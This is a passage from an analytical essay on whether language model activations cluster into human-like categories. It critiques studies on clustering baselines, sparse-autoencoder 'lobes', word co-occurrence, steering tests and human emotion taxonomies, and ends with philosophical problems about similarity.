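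Shani and colleagues say they tested whether models "naturally organize" the items into human-like categories. But they set the number of clusters to match the number of human categories, so their result concerns only where the boundaries between clusters lie.

Picking the layer with the highest AMI can exaggerate the gain over the input vectors, but with over a thousand items it can't raise a chance-level score to 0.55. This choice probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the average over all layers was also higher than the score for the input vectors.

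Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods for making static word vectors, scored about as well as modern models did at their best layers. The comparison favoured the modern models, since static vectors have no layers to choose from. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. The activations therefore contain the human categories, but statistics about which words occur together are enough to produce most of the match.

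The study also compared eight prompt templates and four ways of combining a word's tokens on eight models, and repeated the clustering from different random starts. The random starts hardly mattered, and the researchers report that the results are robust to the prompts and the ways of combining tokens. When they followed OLMo-7B through training, the AMI rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps. The model therefore learns the match, which the word list and k-means alone don't produce.

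### Robins, penguins and compression

People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, but a partition only records that both are birds. The psychology studies included ratings of typicality, or how good an example of its category each item is. Shani and colleagues compared these ratings with the cosine between the vectors for each item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird". For most models, the correlation was below 0.2, so typicality accounted for less than 4% of the variation in the ranks. BERT's input vectors had the highest correlation among the language models, at 0.38.

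This is a real mismatch that the AMI does not show, although part of it may come from the test. The word "bird" also appears in proverbs and recipes, so its vector may not be at the centre of the vectors for individual birds. Measuring each item's distance from the average vector of the category's other members would show how much this affects the result.

The typicality results also make the choice of layer more important. The layers whose clusters best matched the human categories correlated less strongly with typicality than the input vectors did. Choosing a layer for its clusters would therefore make the models look more human-like in their categories but less so in typicality.

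The study's main conclusion is that models compress information more aggressively than people do. To measure this, the researchers gave each partition a cost,

cost = information in the cluster labels + average squared distance from the cluster centre.

The information term is low when there are few clusters or their sizes are very unequal. In every model, the k-means clusters had a lower (better) total score than the human categories. The researchers interpret this as a sign that people give up efficiency to preserve meaning.

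That result was nearly inevitable, because k-means minimises these squared distances and the researchers measured the human categories in the same activations. At the same k, the human categories could at best match an ideal k-means solution on the distance term, and any other sensible way of sorting the words would also tend to score worse. A fairer comparison would take the clusters from one model and test whether they still score better than the human categories in another model's activations.

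### Lobes of features

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) compares groups of concepts inside a model to the lobes of a brain. It studies about 16,000 features, the units of a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each feature has a direction in activation space, and the paper tests whether features that are active in the same texts also point in similar directions.

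To find out, they ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and counted how often each pair of features was active in the same block. They grouped the features by these counts, without using their directions, and called the groups lobes. With two groups, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. With three, the English group split roughly into short messages and dialogue on one side and scientific papers on the other. They named each group by counting which kinds of document activated it most, which is a better basis for a name than looking at a few typical members.

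The researchers then also clustered the features by direction and compared the two partitions. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the average for randomly permuted labels. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, whose accuracy on held-out features was 74 standard deviations above the result for random directions.

These baselines rule out the hypothesis that a feature's direction is unrelated to the texts in which it is active. But that is a weak null hypothesis, and being many standard deviations above chance reveals little about how strong the relation is. With 16,000 features in two equal groups, an AMI of about 0.06 would be 954 standard deviations above chance. With ten equal groups, reaching that level would require an AMI of about 0.16.

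The choice of similarity measure also favours a match. Li and colleagues tried five ways of turning the counts into similarities and reported the significance for the phi coefficient, which agreed best with the directions. Choosing among five measures can't explain a gap of 954 standard deviations. The group for code and mathematics also appeared with all five, so at least that division doesn't depend on the choice of measure.

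None of this supports calling the clusters "lobes". A brain lobe has recognised borders, whereas the clustering method would have divided even a continuum into two or three groups. The borders on the two-dimensional map aren't good evidence of real ones, because the researchers made the map with t-SNE, which can create gaps. The researchers also compare the clusters with brain regions by function, citing regions such as Broca's area, which is involved in producing speech. But in the model, "function" means only that features are active in the same stretch of text. To show that a lobe does something, the researchers would have to disable its features and find that the model loses one ability, such as writing code, while keeping others.

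"Topics" would be a more accurate name than "lobes". Plain word vectors such as GloVe would be a good baseline, since words from computer code probably lie close together there too. Li and colleagues call their analogies, including the comparison with brains, "playful" and "not meant to be precise".

The same paper contains a clearer example of labels shaping a result. The researchers looked for parallelograms such as Austria–Vienna and Switzerland–Bern, where the step from country to capital should be the same. At first they found mostly noise, partly because the main direction of variation in an early layer reflected word length. The parallelograms became much clearer after they used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. Removing the effect of word length is reasonable, but the method also used labels for which pairs belonged together.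 With more dimensions than word pairs, it can pull even randomly labelled pairs into tight groups. A fair test would be to find the directions using some countries and look for the parallelograms in others.

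## What a match that survives testing is evidence for

Suppose a model's clusters match a human taxonomy T at most layers and with several linkages, and match it better than an untrained model's clusters do. Researchers with such a result usually want to say more than that two partitions agree. Their reasoning has three steps, and bolder versions add a fourth:

1. The activations group in the same way as T.
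2. The match beats its baselines, so neither chance nor the procedure explains it.
3. The best remaining explanation is that the model has T.
4. Nobody taught the model T, so T must be a real division of the mind.

Steps 1 and 2 are measurements. Step 3 depends on which explanations the researchers considered. The word "has" is also ambiguous, since activations can carry a grouping that the rest of the computation doesn't use. Step 4 requires that T describe people well and that the model reached T independently of the people who believe in it.

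### Word statistics

A model might match WordNet simply because related words tend to appear near each other in text. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart worked out what this tendency would do to word vectors. For each pair of words they computed

M = (P₁₂ − P₁P₂) / ½(P₁₂ + P₁P₂),

where P₁₂ is the probability that the two words occur close together, and P₁P₂ is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. M is 0 for unrelated words and positive for words that attract each other. On average, M fell as the number of steps between two words in WordNet grew. The curve that Nava and Wyart fitted shrinks by about 71% with each extra step.

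Word2Vec's static word vectors in effect store the leading eigenvectors of the table of M values. An invented example with four words shows what follows. Suppose M is 1 for each word with itself, 0.5 for flower with tree and for bird with fish, and 0.2 for every other pair. The eigenvectors are:

| flower, tree, bird, fish | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.9 | nothing |
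| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1.1 | plants from animals |
| 1, −1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | flower from tree |
| 0, 0, 1, −1 | 0.5 | bird from fish |

The split between plants and animals comes before the finer splits because 0.5 is larger than 0.2. An analyst who ran PCA on these vectors would see a biological tree appear, from the broadest split to the finest, although the calculation used only counts of neighbouring words. Nava and Wyart prove that the same order holds in any balanced binary tree if M is positive and falls with distance.

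They tested the prediction on trees of 15 words from WordNet, using up to 5,000 trees under each starting word. In both Word2Vec and the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, the leading eigenvectors matched the theory much better than they did when the words were shuffled. Park and colleagues had reported that a category's vector is nearly perpendicular to the difference between a subcategory's vector and the category's vector. Vectors computed from the fitted curve alone, without any language model, also reproduced this result.

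This shows that co-occurrence is enough to produce the geometry, but not that Gemma acquired its geometry this way. The theory covers Word2Vec-style vectors, not language model training, the test left out ambiguous words, and unembedding vectors are not activations.

The same algebra gives other shapes when M depends on another kind of distance. Karkada and colleagues derived the circle of months from co-occurrence that depends on the time of year, and they extend the result to places. If co-occurrence depends on the distance between two places, the components are waves across a map, and a linear probe can recover latitude and longitude from them.

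Emotion words could work the same way. If pleasant words mostly appear near other pleasant words, a valence axis would appear in the vectors of any model trained on the text. To check this, a researcher could count how often the 171 emotion words occur near each other in a public training corpus, compute the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix, and compare them with the model's principal components.

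Some evidence suggests that how often pairs of words occur together doesn't fully explain how models arrange words. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, placed about 300 words in short prompts, such as one about the feelings a word evokes, and compared the words' arrangement across 23 models. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled Word2Vec or GloVe. The resemblance fell when the researchers shuffled which word went into which prompt, and it fell more in deeper layers.

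Language models share structure that static word vectors lack. That structure could still come from text, since the models also learn patterns that span many words. It also may not be the part that matches human categories. Word2Vec, which produces static word vectors, matched human categories for fruit, furniture and birds about as well as modern models did.

### Structure learned from text is still structure

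A defender of step 3 can reply that a language model learns everything from text, so tracing a grouping to word statistics explains how the model learned it without showing that the model lacks it.

An experiment with made-up words supports this reply. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented eight entities with names such as "ruper" and arranged them in a tree with three levels of splits. Entities on the same branch shared invented properties, so entities closer together in the tree had more properties in common. The researchers mixed sentences about these properties into the ordinary training text of several open models, and these sentences made up about 2 to 4% of the tokens. No sentence mentioned the tree.

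Before this training, clustering the activations for the eight names did not recover the tree. Afterwards, it recovered the tree perfectly in OLMo 2 1B and almost perfectly in a small Pythia model. Eight items can form 315 trees of this balanced shape, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck, although the published trees come from a single run.

The researchers also tested the models' predictions by giving one entity a property that no other entity had. The models then gave its nearest relative in the tree a higher probability of having that property than of having properties given only to entities in other categories. This difference disappeared when the training sentences contained no shared properties. The same text therefore produced both a taxonomy in the activations and a tendency to generalise along it. The researchers did not alter the activations, so the experiment does not show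 whether the clusters caused the generalisation.

This restores support for the claims that a model's activations carry T and that training put it there. But a taxonomy of this kind can be shallow. In the same study, generalisation along the tree faded once the sentences stopped, and a few examples in a prompt could make the models follow a different grouping. "The model has T" may therefore mean only that the model uses T unless the context suggests otherwise.

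The reply doesn't show that a match reveals a special mechanism for hierarchies, because co-occurrence produces the same geometry without one. It doesn't support step 4 either. English speakers write about fear and nervousness together, English-speaking psychologists put the two words in one family, and the model learns from what both groups have written. Because the model's clusters and the psychologists' categories aren't independent, a match between them doesn't confirm either.

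### Testing whether a model uses the groups

Steering with a single vector does not show that the model relies on the grouping the vector belongs to. Choi and Weber steered between joy and anger and concluded that "the geometric structure uncovered in our earlier analyses is functionally meaningful". But that structure was a V-shaped map of up to 20 emotions, and the experiment tested only one line across it.

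To test the grouping, a researcher can compare swaps within a family with swaps between families. Suppose the vectors for "afraid" and "gloomy" are equally far from the vector for "nervous", but T puts only "afraid" in the same family as "nervous". The researcher takes stories about a nervous character, replaces the "nervous" component with one of the other two, and records something the family should influence, such as whether the character looks for a way out. If the model uses the family, swapping in "gloomy" should have a larger effect than swapping in "afraid". One such trio proves little, since "gloomy" may differ from "nervous" in other ways, so the researcher needs many. The researcher should also redraw the family borders at random to see how often the difference is equally large.

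A test that makes the model answer either "fear" or "sadness" will show what looks like a border even when the activations change smoothly, because the answer has to flip somewhere.

None of the emotion or moral studies described above ran such a test, but two studies of everyday categories come close. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, asked four models questions such as whether robins are "daxable" given that birds are. They searched the activations for a part that carries the relation "B is a kind of A". If such a part exists, copying it from the question about robins into the same question about orchids should change the answer about orchids from no to yes.

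On a balanced set of new questions, the copied part had the predicted effect 80 to 85% of the time. The researchers then tried harder cases, in which category members were unlike their category and non-members were like it. By a measure derived from human judgments, for example, a bee is more similar to "bird" than a penguin is. With that measure, the success rate fell to between 63 and 67%. With a different measure of similarity, it fell by only 3 to 5 percentage points. So the models' answers depend on something that tracks both category membership and similarity. People's judgments also reflect both. They agree that penguins are birds, but they are more likely to assume that a new property of birds applies to robins than to penguins.

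The closest thing to a swap test comes from Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They changed only the direct parent of an item, for instance by pushing the activations for "Tokyo" away from Japan and towards China. Tokyo should then still be in Eastern Asia and in Asia. If they pushed it towards France instead, the region should change to Western Europe and the continent to Europe. For places in Llama 3.1 8B, the predictions came true at these rates:

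| Edit | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the region (Japan to China) | changes, 42% | stays, 85% | stays, 85% |
| To another continent (Japan to France) | changes, 30% | changes, 56% | changes, 63% |

These results are partial evidence that the model uses the hierarchy, because the higher levels mostly responded to the edits as they should. But an edit that does nothing also leaves the continent unchanged, and more than half of the edits within a region failed to change the country. A stricter score would include only the edits that changed the country, and count how often the continent stayed Asia. The edits may also differ in size, because each one is proportional to the distance between the two countries' vectors, and France's vector is probably further from Japan's than China's is.

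If the model worked out the continent from the country, the continent should change to Europe only where the country changes to France, but the continent changed about twice as often as the country. Sakata and colleagues say their results don't show that the model reasons step by step up the tree.

Their study also shows that being able to decode a category from a model's activations can be weak evidence that the model uses it. In Qwen3 14B, the researchers could read the correct parent category of an animal or plant from the activations 80% of the time, but pushing along the same directions changed the model's answer only 12% of the time. The researchers in both studies also supplied the categories and did not test whether the model uses clusters found without labels.

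### The human yardstick

Calling a match "human-like" assumes that the human scheme describes people. Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption for emotions in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, using the test that researchers now apply to language models. They trained classifiers on three sets of human data with emotion labels, then clustered the same data without the labels.

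| Data | Classifier accuracy | Clusters without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scans of 16 people imagining happy, sad or frightening scenes | 46% (guessing: 33%) | one cluster in 8 people, two in 6, three in 2 |
| Heart measurements of 46 people in daily life, with their own emotion words | 47%, above chance | a number that varied from person to person |
| Ratings of film clips on 14 scales, such as pleasantness and safety | 47% (guessing: 11%) | three clusters for nine emotions |

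The clusters did not correspond consistently to the emotion labels in any of the three. For instance, one cluster of film clips mixed adoration, awe, nostalgia, romance, sexual desire and aesthetic appreciation.

Azari and colleagues offer two explanations and say they can't decide between them from their data. The emotion categories may be real but affect such measurements so weakly that other influences hide them. Or each emotion word may cover a varied population of episodes with no common signature. Lisa Feldman Barrett, the last author, is a leading advocate of the second view. The team checked that its method could find categories planted in simulated brain scans, but how much that check shows depends on how closely the simulation resembles a brain.

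In language models, as in the human recordings, probes can identify emotion categories but clusters barely match them, so a poor match doesn't show that a model is unlike us. A perfect match would be more surprising, because activations that fell neatly into Ekman's families would be more clearly grouped than any of these human recordings. They would resemble how people write about emotion more than how their brains and hearts respond.

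Even the number of emotions found in human data depends on the analysis. People who watched the film clips had also chosen from 34 emotion words. The original study found 24 to 26 kinds of emotion in those choices. When Azari and colleagues reanalysed the same choices, they found five dimensions using parallel analysis, and with another method they found no smaller set that could replace the 34 words.

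Moral foundations theory is disputed too. In 2023 its proponents split fairness into equality and proportionality, while critics such as the psychologist Kurt Gray argue that all moral judgment rests on perceived harm. It is therefore unclear whether OLMo's clusters fail to match the foundations because the model organises morality differently from people or because the theory is wrong about how people organise it.

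Scoring rival taxonomies on the same activations avoids assuming that one of them is right. Sobotka and colleagues did a version of this with their invented entities. After training a model on one tree, they trained it on a second tree that regrouped the same names, and measured its generalisation against both. Generalisation along the first tree weakened as generalisation along the second strengthened, so the comparison could distinguish which taxonomy the model was using. With real taxonomies, the comparison would show which one best fits a model of written language, but would not settle which one is true of people.

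### Why no grouping is favoured in advance

A philosophical problem about similarity underlies these disputes. The philosopher Nelson Goodman, in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". Any two things are alike in some respects and unlike in others, so calling them similar is largely uninformative until someone names the respects that matter. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport, a bystander may notice shape and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the passenger about destination, so each would sort the same bags differently.

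The physicist Satosi Watanabe turned this into a theorem. If every possible set of objects counts as a property that its members share, then any two of n objects share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties, because each of the other n − 2 objects can be in the set or out of it. For the six emotion words used earlier, grief and sadness share 16 properties, and so do grief and excitement. One property that grief and excitement share is "being either grief or excitement". If all properties count equally, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other, so the result is called the ugly duckling theorem.

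The obvious reply is that properties don't count equally. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) gives more weight to sets that a short computer program can generate, which would penalise artificial sets. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, so the weights still depend on which language is chosen. *Semantic Measures for the Comparison of Units of Language, Concepts or Instances* (2013) gives a psychological answer, that people compare mental representations, which include only some of a thing's properties.

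A language model's activations are partial representations in the same sense. Training has made some differences between them large and others small, so clustering the activations isn't arbitrary in the way the theorem describes. But training doesn't fully determine how much each difference counts, because the analyst has to decide whether to whiten the vectors.

Prediction can give us reason to prefer one grouping over another without settling that question. People who hear that robins have sesamoid bones expect sparrows to have them too, but are less sure about whales. "Bird" is a useful category because it supports such inferences about many properties, while "robin or whale" supports hardly any. Intervention is another test, because moving an item into a real category should change many of its properties together. Both tests apply to a model's behaviour, so their results don't depend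 on how an analyst measures distance between activations.

More than one way of grouping the same items may survive testing. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that bears and whales are likely to share an anatomical property because both are mammals, while tigers and eagles may share a way of hunting because both are predators. A model that predicts both kinds of property well must group animals in at least two ways, and an analyst who divides its activations into a single set of clusters will see at most one of them.
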